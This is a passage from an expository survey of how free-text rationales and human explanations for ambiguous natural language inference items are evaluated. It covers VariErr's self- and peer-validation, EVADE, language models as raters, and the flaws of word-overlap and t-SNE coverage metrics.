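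Wiegreffe and colleagues came closer to such a test by changing the explanations in the prompt. They first gave GPT-3 examples with explanations from e-SNLI, then replaced those explanations with ones they had carefully written themselves. Crowdworkers compared the resulting rationales side by side for 250 SNLI items, and preferred those from the researchers' prompts in 42% of comparisons and those from the e-SNLI prompts in 31%, with no preference in the rest.

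The better examples also helped GPT-3's rationales compete with human explanations. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's rationale to the human explanation of the same item 25% of the time when its prompts used e-SNLI explanations. This rose to 41% with the researchers' explanations, though crowdworkers still chose the human explanation more often.

This is good evidence that the quality of the examples affected that model's rationales. It doesn't show how GPT-3 would have done with no examples. The explanations also all supported one fixed label per item, so neither experiment shows whether several people's reasons for different labels would help in the same way.

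### Raters who reject the label

When an item is ambiguous, raters may also mark down a sound rationale because they disagree with the label it supports. In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that they themselves struggled to judge rationales fairly when they thought the label was wrong.

To solve this, they gave GPT-3 the dataset's label and had it write a rationale for that label. They showed crowdworkers only that label and told them to treat it as correct even if they disagreed. The drawback is that GPT-3 was no longer explaining its own answer. When it had to choose labels itself, it matched the dataset on only 46% of the SNLI items, yet its rationales for the items it got wrong were rated about as highly as the others.

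Other researchers rate only the rationales for items that the model labelled correctly. Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning*, did this for two non-NLI tasks, pronoun resolution and common sense. Their raters first chose a label, then decided whether the rationale justified it, with "weak yes" and "weak no" as intermediate options. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that leaving out the model's errors may make its rationales look better than they are. On an ambiguous item, "correct" would also have to mean matching the majority label, so raters would never check a rationale for a minority label.

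Asking raters to accept the label for the sake of argument works better here, because they can do it for each label in turn. But it doesn't help a rater who can't see how anyone would arrive at the label. For example, a rater might take the Stephanopoulos hypothesis to be about the size of his following, while a model defends contradiction by arguing that one event doesn't win anyone a large following overnight. The rationale assumes that he has a large following, so this rater may read it as an argument for entailment. One of LiveNLI's annotators chose contradiction for this reason, and reading that explanation would show the rater that the dispute can be about the cause of the following rather than its size.

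Several human explanations are more useful than one for rating a rationale. A single explanation might come from someone who misread the item, and it shows only one of the possible readings. With ten, a rater can see which readings recur and which labels people attach to them. A sensible procedure would be to judge the rationale before reading the human explanations, then read them and record any change of verdict. That would show how much the explanations affect the ratings, which matters because they could mislead raters. Even ten explanations can leave out a good reason, so raters should not reject a rationale just because nobody gave the same reason.

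Jiang and colleagues report no test of such a procedure. They hid each item's label distribution from their rater, which prevents bias against unpopular labels but also keeps the rater from seeing that anyone chose them. In VariErr's second round, annotators judged one another's explanations of the same item, but not explanations written by models.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers have relied on automatic scores of word overlap, such as BLEU. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, tested whether better scores correspond to better ratings. For each of 100 e-SNLI items, they collected five crowdworker ratings of the human explanation and of each of seven models' rationales.

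The models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.8 to 29.0, and they also differed widely on BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained on human judgments of text. But crowdworkers' ratings of correctness, grammar and common sense did not differ significantly between the models furthest apart on these scores. Crowdworkers rated only one model significantly higher than some of the others for correctness. Other models had better automatic scores than that one, and some had worse scores than the models it beat.

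The ratings may be part of the problem. Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because the crowdworkers had finished suspiciously fast, and the human explanations ranked in the lower half on every question. Either the models wrote better explanations than e-SNLI's annotators, or the explanations and ratings were too noisy to separate good models from bad ones. In both cases, a gain of several BLEU points on e-SNLI is poor evidence that readers will find the rationales better.

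Yordanov and colleagues found a similar mismatch on their common-sense task. Human raters gave 31 out of 100 to the model that scored highest on the strictest version of BLEU, and 49 to a model with a lower BLEU score. Comparing a rationale with several human explanations might make automatic scores more useful, but a good rationale could still use different words or give a different reason from all of them.

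In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) studied free-text rationales on reasoning tasks that include NLI. They concluded that the rationales people rate highly are not necessarily the most useful for a further task. A highly rated rationale may therefore not improve label predictions.

### Language models as raters

A language model can read a rationale together with its item, so it is a more promising rater than a count of shared words. In an early approach, Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write five rationales per SNLI item and trained a smaller model on human verdicts to pick the one that people would accept. All three crowdworkers accepted its choice on 39% of the test items, compared with 15% for a random choice and 32% for the rationale to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. The best possible result was 52%, because the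 other items had no rationale that all three accepted. A version given only the rationales still reached 31%, so style accounted for much of what the smaller model had learned.

More recent models can rate rationales without special training. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, asked GPT-3.5 to score 100 human explanations from e-SNLI for informativeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared its scores with those of trained research assistants, whom they hired after finding that crowdworkers barely agreed with one another. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the model's categories match the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

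| Scale | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

GPT-3.5 could usually distinguish a poor explanation from a good one, but not a good one from a slightly better one. It also did badly at choosing the more informative of two e-SNLI explanations, with an F1 below 0.40 even when the research assistants' scores differed by three points. This is a reason not to use such a model to detect the modest improvements that better prompts tend to produce. Neither measure tests validity directly, and people wrote all the explanations, so the results may not apply to a fluent rationale that supports the wrong label.

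Evidence from 2026 on newer raters is mixed:

- *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three models to judge other models' explanations of their own answers. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, agreed closely with each other on trustworthiness, but the third, Gemma3-27B, agreed with neither. None of the three correlated significantly with human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.50, which might be real but too uncertain to establish with so small a sample.
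- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compared models with a legal expert on 30 court documents. Agreement was at best fair, and too unstable to rely on.
- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had more success with explanations of software failures. Models matched people well on whether an explanation gave the cause and a way to act on it, but less well on whether it was brief enough, which people also disagreed about.

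A model can hardly match human ratings when the human raters disagree. In NLI, this is a particular problem when rating whether a rationale supports the label, where agreement among Wiegreffe and colleagues' crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.04. High agreement between two models doesn't solve this problem, since both may apply the same mistaken standard.

In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), four open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote rationales for the 500 ambiguous NLI items in VariErr, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each of their own rationales justified its label. The models' average scores were between 0.71 and 0.85 when they rated one rationale at a time, but between 0.50 and 0.73 when they rated all their rationales for an item together. The smallest Llama model's average fell from 0.80 to 0.50 for the same rationales.

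The higher scores look inflated. The models wrote rationales for all three labels on almost every item, whereas VariErr's four annotators together explained an average of 1.76 labels per item. After each model scored its rationales one at a time and discarded the weak ones, between 2.7 and 3.0 labels per item still had at least one rationale. The annotators could have missed a valid label on some items, but probably not on nearly every one.

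The models were stricter when they saw the alternatives, but still not reliable. Zuo and colleagues ranked the labels by these scores and checked the 100 most doubtful against the errors that VariErr's annotators had found in their own work. The best result was 31 matches, about twice what chance would give, and came from the larger Llama model when it also saw the other models' rationales. The smaller models did little better than chance. The test is indirect because the annotators had judged their own explanations and nobody had rated the models' rationales. A low score might therefore have correctly reflected a bad rationale even when the label was valid.

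## Checking whether a reason supports its label

Unlike LiveNLI, VariErr records whether anyone else accepts an annotator's explanation. Four annotators first labelled and explained 500 items. At least a month later, Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked the same four people to judge all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, without showing who had written them. For each item, an annotator saw every pair together, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know". This took each person about 15 hours and produced 7,732 validity judgments in total, 158 of them "I don't know".

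This question is broader than the support question that Jiang and colleagues used for GPT-3's rationales. An annotator can answer "no" because the explanation gets the premise wrong, or because it is accurate about the premise but supports a different label.

Annotators can also accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose. In one item, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. In the first round, two annotators chose only entailment, explaining that the picture hit Tommy. In the second round, both also accepted another annotator's explanation for neutral, that the head might be another man's. Their first-round labels didn't indicate that they would find this reading reasonable.

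### When a label counts as an error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues use the judgments to define two kinds of approval:

- An explanation is self-validated if its own author answers yes.
- It is peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators answer yes.

A label is an error if none of its explanations is self-validated. This rule resembles ordinary adjudication, in which annotators discuss an item and sometimes withdraw their original answer, but here they don't have to agree on one label.

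In one item, the premise is that newspapers may charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels:

| Label | Explanation | Author's judgment | "Yes" from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 |
| Neutral | The premise mentions only how low the price may be | Yes | 3 |
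| Neutral | The premise doesn't give the maximum cost | Yes | 3 |
| Contradiction | The premise gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 |

The entailment and contradiction labels are errors because annotators rejected their own explanations for them, and there were no others. The neutral label is valid. Contradiction would also be valid under a rule based on peer validation, since two other annotators accepted its explanation. But the annotator who wrote that explanation was probably right to withdraw it, because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest.

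Under this rule, a popular label is less likely to be counted as an error, because a label remains valid if at least one author approves their own explanation. A label with four explanations has four chances to meet that condition instead of one.

### How much survived

The annotators stood by most of their work, and agreement on the labels (Krippendorff's alpha) rose as unapproved pairs dropped out:

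| | Label-explanation pairs | Different labels, summed over items | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated | 1,712 (88.6%) | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated | 1,601 (82.8%) | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Under self-validation, 129 of the 878 labels, or about 15%, therefore count as errors. The rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and 6% for neutral. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified 188 of the 500 items as errors. That figure must count something else, perhaps items with at least one self-rejected explanation, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items.

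The rise in agreement is limited evidence that the removed labels were errors. Peer validation removes the labels whose explanations most colleagues reject, so the remaining labels would agree better even if every removed label were a reasonable minority view. Many items still had two or three labels after either filter, which is more informative. Some of the disagreement in VariErr is error, but much of it remains after people have reconsidered their reasons.

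Authors and peers disagreed most about explanations for the neutral label. Authors, peers or both rejected 153 of these explanations, and peers alone rejected 92 of them. For entailment and contradiction, peers usually rejected the explanations that authors rejected. The choice between author and peer validation therefore matters most for neutral, which is also the most common label.

### Can a model find the same errors?

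Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least likely to be wrong. The table gives the number of real errors in each method's top 100 and its average precision. Average precision has a maximum of 100 and is higher when errors are nearer the top of the whole ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Errors in top 100 | Average precision |
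|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 17.6 |
| Datamaps | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 31.3 |
| Votes of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 35 | 32.5 |
| Votes of VariErr's four annotators | 42 | 40.8 |
| Peers' "yes" answers | 47 | 46.5 |

Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology are older error detectors that do not use explanations. Datamaps trains a small model on the labels and flags those that the model gives a low probability throughout training. Metadata Archaeology flags labels whose probabilities change during training the way those of known errors do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received all the explanations for an item and estimated the probability that each made sense for its label. The researchers averaged these estimates for each label.

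GPT-4, a model from 2023, found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the annotators' peers did, but it did much worse over the full ranking. Access to explanations may have helped it, although GPT-3.5 had the same access and did no better than the older methods. In the sample output printed with the prompt, the newspaper item's entailment explanation has a probability of 0.0 and its contradiction explanation has 0.9. The error rule counts the contradiction score as a miss, but two of the three human peers made the same judgment.

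Most of GPT-4's other misses were also on items where people disagree on the label. At least 43 of the 54 valid labels in its top 100 came from items with more than one valid label. GPT-4 could detect unusual or contested labels, but often could not distinguish them from wrong ones.

The four annotators' votes predicted errors better than ChaosNLI's hundred votes did, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues take as evidence that a few trained annotators can do better than a large crowd. But the comparison favours the four, because they also decided which labels were errors, and each extra vote for a label came with another explanation that could keep it from being judged an error. When the researchers used Datamaps to rank labels with equal numbers of votes, average precision rose to 50.4, the best result. This suggests that even a weak automatic method can be useful alongside human judgments.

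### Models that write and score their own rationales

Hiring trained annotators for two rounds is expensive. EVADE, a method Zuo and colleagues tested on the same 500 items, uses language models instead of annotators in both rounds.

In the first step, a model receives the premise, the hypothesis and one of the three labels, and lists every distinct reason for that label. The researchers repeat this for the other two labels. The prompt allows the model to give no reasons if the label seems false, but the models rarely used this option and gave reasons for nearly every label. Each model produced between 3,920 and 8,845 rationales, compared with 1,933 explanations from the four annotators together.

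The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. Asking a model to list every reason why a statement is true encourages it to argue for the statement, even if the prompt later allows an empty answer. VariErr's annotators weren't pushed in this way because they chose their own labels. The larger Llama model occasionally responded that the premise didn't support the statement, so there was nothing to explain. The researchers deleted 17 outputs of this kind.

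In the second step, the model scores its own rationales from 0 to 1. A rationale passes if its score is above a threshold, and a label is an error if none of its rationales passes. Zuo and colleagues tried three amounts of context:

- one rationale at a time, with nothing to compare it with;
- all the model's own rationales for the item together;
- the rationales of all four models together, about 42 per item.

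Models may have given lower scores when they were shown rival reasons because a weak argument for contradiction looks worse beside a strong one for neutral, which is the intended effect of the comparison. Another plausible explanation is that a small model handles a long list poorly. With all four models' rationales shown, the smaller Qwen model's average fell to 0.38, while the larger Qwen model's was 0.70, so the length of the list probably matters.

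The thresholds also varied widely. Zuo and colleagues chose one for each model and context, between 0.7 and 0.9 for rationales scored alone and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the others. A rationale scoring 0.5 could therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. The researchers looked for thresholds that produced labels matching ChaosNLI's votes and VariErr's validated labels. EVADE needs no people to write or judge reasons, but this version still relied on human data to set the thresholds.

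After filtering, most models still kept more labels than people did. Given all the rationales, the larger Llama model kept 2.33 labels per item and the larger Qwen model 2.15, compared with 1.50 after the annotators' self-validation. Only the smaller Qwen model came down to the human level, at 1.49.

Zuo and colleagues write that scoring one rationale at a time "consistently" works best for finding the annotators' self-identified errors, but their results don't support this. The table gives average precision, with the number of errors in the top 100 in brackets:

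| Model | One rationale | Own rationales | All models' rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 15.3 (21) | 13.9 (12) | 13.9 (14) |
| Llama, 70 billion | 18.4 (24) | 22.6 (26) | 26.8 (31) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16.4 (19) | 13.6 (15) | 14.5 (17) |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 18.8 (26) | 16.7 (21) | 18.8 (22) |

The smaller models did best with one rationale at a time, while the larger Llama model improved each time it was given more context. The larger Qwen model found the most errors in its top 100 with one rationale, but its average precision was the same with one as with all. More context clearly helped only the larger Llama model, and four models are too few to recommend a setting.

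The best of these results was above Datamaps' 22.8 but below GPT-4's 31.3, and well below the 46.5 from human peers. GPT-4 had an easier task because it judged the same explanations that the annotators approved or rejected, while the EVADE models judged their own rationales.

### Training on the labels that remain

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether the filtered labels are useful for training. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI's single labels. They then fine-tuned them again on the 500 VariErr items, dividing the probability equally among each item's remaining labels. If entailment and neutral remained, for example, each received 50%. Finally, they tested how well the models predicted the votes of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators on 550 other items.

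The researchers measured this with F1, which rewards choosing the right label, and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the predicted distribution matches the human one and grows as they differ. A selection of the results:

| Labels used for the 500 items | BERT F1 | BERT KL | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' first-round labels | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
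| The same without self-identified errors | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| All three labels on every item | 0.450 | 0.118 | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| Larger Llama's labels, filtered with all rationales in view | 0.621 | 0.072 | 0.635 | 0.082 |
| ChaosNLI's votes | 0.653 | 0.071 | 0.699 | 0.055 |

Removing the errors that people had found in their own work made the match with ChaosNLI worse on both measures for both models. This is surprising if the removed labels were mistakes, but KL divergence favours cautious predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose neutral and 40 choose entailment. A model that gives neutral 98% and each other label 1% has the right top label, but its KL divergence is almost three times that of a model that gives each label a third.

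Removing labels makes the training distributions less spread out, since more items end up with a single label at 100%. The row with all three labels shows how much this spread affects KL divergence. Three of the models produced all three labels before filtering, which gives no information about individual items. These labels still gave a better KL divergence than the annotators' labels, though a much worse F1. Filtering reduced the smaller Qwen model's labels to 1.49 per item, the same as the human average, and they gave KL divergences of 0.257 and 0.272, close to those for the annotators' labels without errors.

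Caution doesn't explain all the results. The larger Llama model's filtered labels beat the unfiltered ones on both measures, so its scores carried useful information about the items. With BERT, the KL divergence was almost as good as after training on ChaosNLI's own votes. Caution alone also can't easily explain why F1 fell after people removed their errors.

Zuo and colleagues also removed the annotators' first-round labels that the models had flagged as errors. This raised F1 in all 24 combinations of scoring model, context and trained model, from 0.584 to as much as 0.642 for BERT and from 0.625 to as much as 0.676 for RoBERTa. It improved KL divergence in only one of the 24. The researchers conclude that removing errors found by models works better than removing errors found by people. This is true for almost every combination, but removing no labels usually gave better KL divergence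 than either method.

These results are about predicting labels. ChaosNLI's votes include some careless and mistaken answers, so removing real errors from a training set can make it match the votes less closely. A better match also doesn't show that the models' rationales were sound. A model could write three poor rationales, still give the right labels high scores, and produce excellent training data.

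### Error or change of mind?

In all of these comparisons, an author's rejection of their own explanation counts as a sign of error, and in some cases it plainly is one. One VariErr premise describes how little effort was made to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuits helped to convert them. One annotator's explanation for entailment was that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, so the annotator may have had another item in mind. All four annotators rejected the explanation, including its author, who had also given a sensible one for contradiction.

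Another item looks more like a change of mind. The premise is that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose neutral because the text doesn't make clear whether they will be delighted. In the second round, this annotator rejected that explanation and accepted a colleague's argument for entailment, that "can savor" implies "will be delighted". The other two annotators found the original explanation sensible. Neutral remained valid only because one of them had also written an explanation for it and stood by it. Without that second explanation, the rule would have counted a reasonable label as an error because the annotator who chose it now preferred another reading.

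In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed VariErr with measurement-error models, which psychologists and survey researchers use to separate what they want to measure from the inconsistency of the people answering. They found that the rate of self-rejection hardly varied between items (a standard deviation of 0.05 in log-odds) but varied a great deal between annotators (1.19). By their estimates, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while an annotator one standard deviation above this would reject about 21% and one the same distance below would reject about 2%.

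This pattern is odd if self-rejection mainly measures error, because difficult items should produce more errors than easy ones. Chew and colleagues did find large differences between items when they defined an error as choosing a label other than the one whose explanations had received the most approval. They conclude that VariErr is better described as a record of several people's consistent interpretations than as repeated attempts at one right answer.

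The large differences in self-rejection probably come more from how strictly people judge than from how well they explain. In the Tommy item, for instance, one annotator rejected all five explanations, including their own. Another model, which covers all the validity judgments, separates the effect of who wrote an explanation from that of who judged it. On an average item, a judge one standard deviation stricter than usual would accept about 76% of explanations, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%. Varying the author by the same amount moves acceptance only between about 89% and 92%. If one annotator had written many more bad explanations, colleagues should have rejected more of them.

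Chew and colleagues also found that some annotators accepted particular annotators' explanations more often than their strictness as judges would predict. They read this as a sign of shared interpretations, but add that annotators could agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. The model also includes people's judgments of their own work, so some of the effect may come from annotators favouring their own explanations. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much annotators differ is rough. However, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) confirms that the four also used the three labels in different proportions.

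Chew and colleagues' result on ambiguity needs more caution. The odds that annotators would reject their own explanations were about a third lower on ambiguous items, which they interpret as people finding their own contested decisions coherent. But they counted an item as ambiguous if annotators had judged explanations for more than one label to be valid. An annotator who approves their own minority explanation can therefore make the item ambiguous, and rejecting it can make the item unambiguous, so some of the association comes from the definition itself.

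People also change their labels when nobody has shown them another argument. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 disputed MNLI items twice, two weeks apart. The crowdworkers repeated their own label 72.6% of the time, while any two of them agreed 58.6% of the time. Since more than a quarter of the answers changed without new information, a single later judgment is an unreliable way to decide whether an earlier one was wrong. The study is small, and the researchers acknowledge that inattention could explain some of the changes. They hoped comparing the two rates would separate ambiguous items from those on which people hold firm but different views, but the resulting categories didn't match experts' opinions of the items.

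VariErr has only one self-judgment for each explanation, so when annotators reject their own explanation, we can't tell whether they made a mistake in the first round, made one in the second, or really changed their minds. It could help to add a round, so that annotators judge their own explanations once before seeing anyone else's and again afterwards, and to ask why they rejected any of them. Their reasons would distinguish errors ("I misread the premise") from changes of mind ("I prefer the other reading").

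Until such data exist, anyone using VariErr to judge a model's rationales would do better to keep the individual judgments than to rely on the error label alone. An explanation that all four annotators reject is a poor reference for any rationale, but one that only its author rejects, such as a neutral reading that two colleagues still find sensible, may be a good one.

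## Comparing a set of rationales with a set of explanations

An explanation that every annotator accepts still gives only one reason, and a good rationale may give another. Slides for a talk hosted by the Lamarr Institute (2025), a German research centre, include an SNLI item in which a man in an Alaska sweatshirt stands behind a counter. The hypothesis that he is wearing a tank top is labelled a contradiction, and two people explained why. One wrote that he can't wear a sweatshirt and a tank top at the same time, and the other wrote that people in Alaska don't usually wear tank tops because it is cold there.

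If a researcher kept only the remark about the weather as a reference explanation, a rationale about the two garments would score badly. Yet the garments are arguably the better reason, because wearing an Alaska sweatshirt doesn't mean that someone is in Alaska.

Such differences are common even when everyone explains the same label. *LiTEx* sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items into its eight kinds of reasoning, and people used more than one kind on 61% of the items. When an item is ambiguous, people may also explain different labels, and an explanation for entailment does not help judge a rationale for neutral.

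*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why people write different texts for the same task. They may want to make different points, and they may word the same point differently. For open-ended tasks such as dialogue, the paper argues that one reference, or even a handful, cannot represent all the reasonable answers. It recommends collecting several texts from people and several from the model, then comparing the two sets. NLI explanations are less open-ended than dialogue, but they vary for both reasons too.

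### Scoring one pair of texts

To compare the two sets, we first need a way to score one rationale against one explanation. Two invented examples for the item about George Stephanopoulos are the explanation "the pundit following is very large" and the rationale "the pundit following is not very large".

Word overlap is the share of words across two texts that have a match in the other text. These texts have 13 words in total, and only "not" has no match, so the overlap is 12/13, or 0.92. Researchers also count matching sequences of two or three words, which makes word order matter. The overlap is then 0.73 for two-word sequences and 0.44 for three-word sequences.

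Part-of-speech overlap works the same way, after a program replaces each word with a tag such as "noun" or "adverb". The explanation has the same tags in the same order as "the birthday cake is too sweet", so the two would match perfectly. This measure captures sentence structure but almost no meaning.

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series has six words, which is all of the explanation and 6/7 of the rationale. The usual version combines the two shares as a harmonic mean:

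2 × 1 × (6/7) / (1 + 6/7) = 0.92

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on shared words. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the score is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a as a vector. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

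Word overlap and ROUGE-L both give a score of 0.92 to two sentences that contradict each other. They give 0 when comparing the explanation with "many commentators support him", which makes nearly the same point. Cosine similarity should handle this paraphrase better, but texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they support opposite labels. Hong and colleagues found that people who disagree on the label sometimes give much the same explanation, so even a perfect measure of similarity couldn't establish that a reason supports its label.

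The scores do carry some information about reasons. In *LiTEx*, the explanations for an item were less similar to one another across the measures when they used more kinds of reasoning. But this is a trend over many items, and a single score can still be badly misleading.

### Best-reference scoring

With several explanations available, a rationale about the sweatshirt no longer needs to resemble the remark about the weather. *LiTEx* compares each rationale with every human explanation for the item and keeps only the highest score. It averages these scores over the item's rationales, then averages the results over all items. For m rationales r and a set of explanations h, an item's score is

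(1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(rᵢ, hⱼ)

where s is any of the measures above.

This solves the problem of the arbitrary reference, but a model can get a high score by repeating one reason. Suppose three people explain why the man in the sweatshirt isn't wearing a tank top. One says the two garments conflict, another mentions the cold, and the third says that staff behind a counter usually dress more formally. Model X writes three nearly identical rationales about the garments, while model Y gives each of the three reasons once, in its own words. The scores that follow are invented.

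| Rationale | Garments | Cold | Formality | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| X2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| X3 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Y1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Y2 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Y3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Model X scores 0.80 and model Y scores 0.63, although X left out two of the three human reasons. The score does not depend on whether each explanation has a matching rationale.

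A simple repair is to also run the comparison in the other direction, by finding each human explanation's highest score against any rationale and averaging those scores. Model X then gets (0.82 + 0.32 + 0.26) / 3 = 0.47, and model Y gets 0.63 again. The original score resembles precision because it depends on how much of the model's output has a human counterpart, while the reversed score resembles recall because it depends on how much of the human explanations' content has a counterpart in the model's output.

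Best-reference scores also rise with the number of explanations, since each extra one is another chance of a close match. The same rationale will tend to score higher against ten LiveNLI explanations than against two from VariErr. Researchers can compare such scores only if they use about the same number of explanations.

### Drawing an outline around the rationales

*LiTEx* measures coverage geometrically instead. It places the embeddings of an item's explanations and rationales on a two-dimensional map, using an algorithm called t-SNE. It then draws the convex hull of the rationales, which is the outline that a rubber band would form around their points, and another hull around the explanations. There are four measures:

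- full coverage, the share of items on which every human explanation lies inside the model's hull;
- partial coverage, the share on which at least one does;
- area recall, the share of the human hull that overlaps with the model's;
- area precision, the share of the model's hull that overlaps with the human one.

For example, if the human hull has an area of 4, the model's hull has an area of 10 and the overlap has an area of 2, area recall is 50% and area precision is 20%. Model X's three near-identical rationales should form a hull that covers almost nothing, so these measures are a reasonable way to address repetition.

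*LiTEx* tested three models on its 1,002 items with a plain prompt, which contained the premise, hypothesis and label and asked for all possible explanations:

| Model | Full coverage | Partial coverage | Area recall | Area precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 21.6% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 4.0% | 20.5% | 17.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

On about four in five items, no human explanation fell inside the model's hull. The models also rank differently than under best-reference scoring. GPT-4o had by far the highest average cosine similarity (0.556) and DeepSeek-v3 the lowest (0.428), yet DeepSeek-v3 fully covered twice as many items as GPT-4o. This may be because DeepSeek-v3's rationales were further apart, which would lower their similarity to the human explanations but enlarge the hull.

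### Why a point inside the outline may not be covered

Checking whether a human explanation falls inside a hull doesn't measure how close it is to any rationale. A hull around three widely separated rationales has a large empty middle, and an explanation that falls there counts as covered even if no rationale resembles it. Another explanation might be almost identical to a rationale but count as missed because it lies just outside the hull.

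*LiTEx* illustrates full coverage with an item about a person standing outside, working a steel apparatus, with a pile of coconuts on the ground. The hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One human explanation is that someone near such a pile would be standing outside, which supports a different conclusion from the hypothesis. A rationale from GPT-4o is that standing outside implies being close to the objects on the ground, which is untrue of most objects outdoors. *LiTEx* treats the rationale as capturing the essence of the explanation. That may be right, but both are poor reasons for the label, and the item counts as a full success.

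The number of rationales matters too. Another rationale can enlarge the hull of the existing points but never shrink it. If points fall at random on a square, their hull covers on average:

- 8% of the square with three points;
- 28% with six;
- 49% with twelve.

A model could therefore raise its coverage by writing more rationales, even if they had nothing to do with the item. A model that writes only one or two rationales has a hull with no area, so it covers practically nothing, however good they are.

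*LiTEx* doesn't report how many rationales each prompt produced, but the numbers may have differed a lot. In EVADE, where every model had the same prompt, the average ranged from 2.6 rationales per label for the larger Qwen model to 5.9 for the smaller Llama model.

The *LiTEx* results suggest that GPT-4o's hulls were larger than the human ones. For a single item, dividing area recall by area precision gives the size of the model's hull relative to the human one, because the overlap cancels out. This is only approximate with averages, but it suggests that GPT-4o's hull was about three times the size of the human one with the plain prompt. When the prompt asked for all possible explanations of every applicable kind, recall tripled to 49.3%, precision stayed almost the same at 5.6%, and the estimate rose to about nine times. Some of the gain in coverage could be real, but a longer list of reasons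 alone would produce the same pattern. A fair test would compare the same number of rationales from each prompt.

### What the map distorts

The maps cause further problems. t-SNE estimates which points are close neighbours in the original embeddings, then arranges them on the page to keep neighbours together as well as possible. Areas and long distances on the map are largely by-products of this arrangement.

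*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that t-SNE can distort the relative sizes of clusters. In one example, one cluster is ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE makes them look about equally large. In another, a tight group of points lies inside a group 50 times as spread out. The map correctly places one group inside the other but greatly exaggerates the size of the smaller one. Area precision and recall are ratios of areas on a t-SNE map, so a model that repeats one reason might get a much larger hull than it should.

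A t-SNE map also depends on its settings, which *LiTEx* doesn't report. One setting is "perplexity", which is roughly the number of close neighbours to assume for each point. Typical values are between 5 and 50, but *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* advises keeping it below the number of points. An item with three explanations and ten rationales has only 13 points, so most typical values would be too high for a separate map of that item. If many items share a map, the position of one item's explanations can depend on sentences about other items. Even runs with identical settings can produce different maps.

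*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that some of these distortions are unavoidable. Adding the same amount to every squared distance between points leaves the map unchanged, so a map with sharply separated clusters can come from data with hardly any separation. When all the points are almost equally far apart, as is common in data with many dimensions, tiny changes in the distances can produce any map t-SNE can draw. It is unclear how close NLI explanations come to this extreme, since they share a subject and many words.

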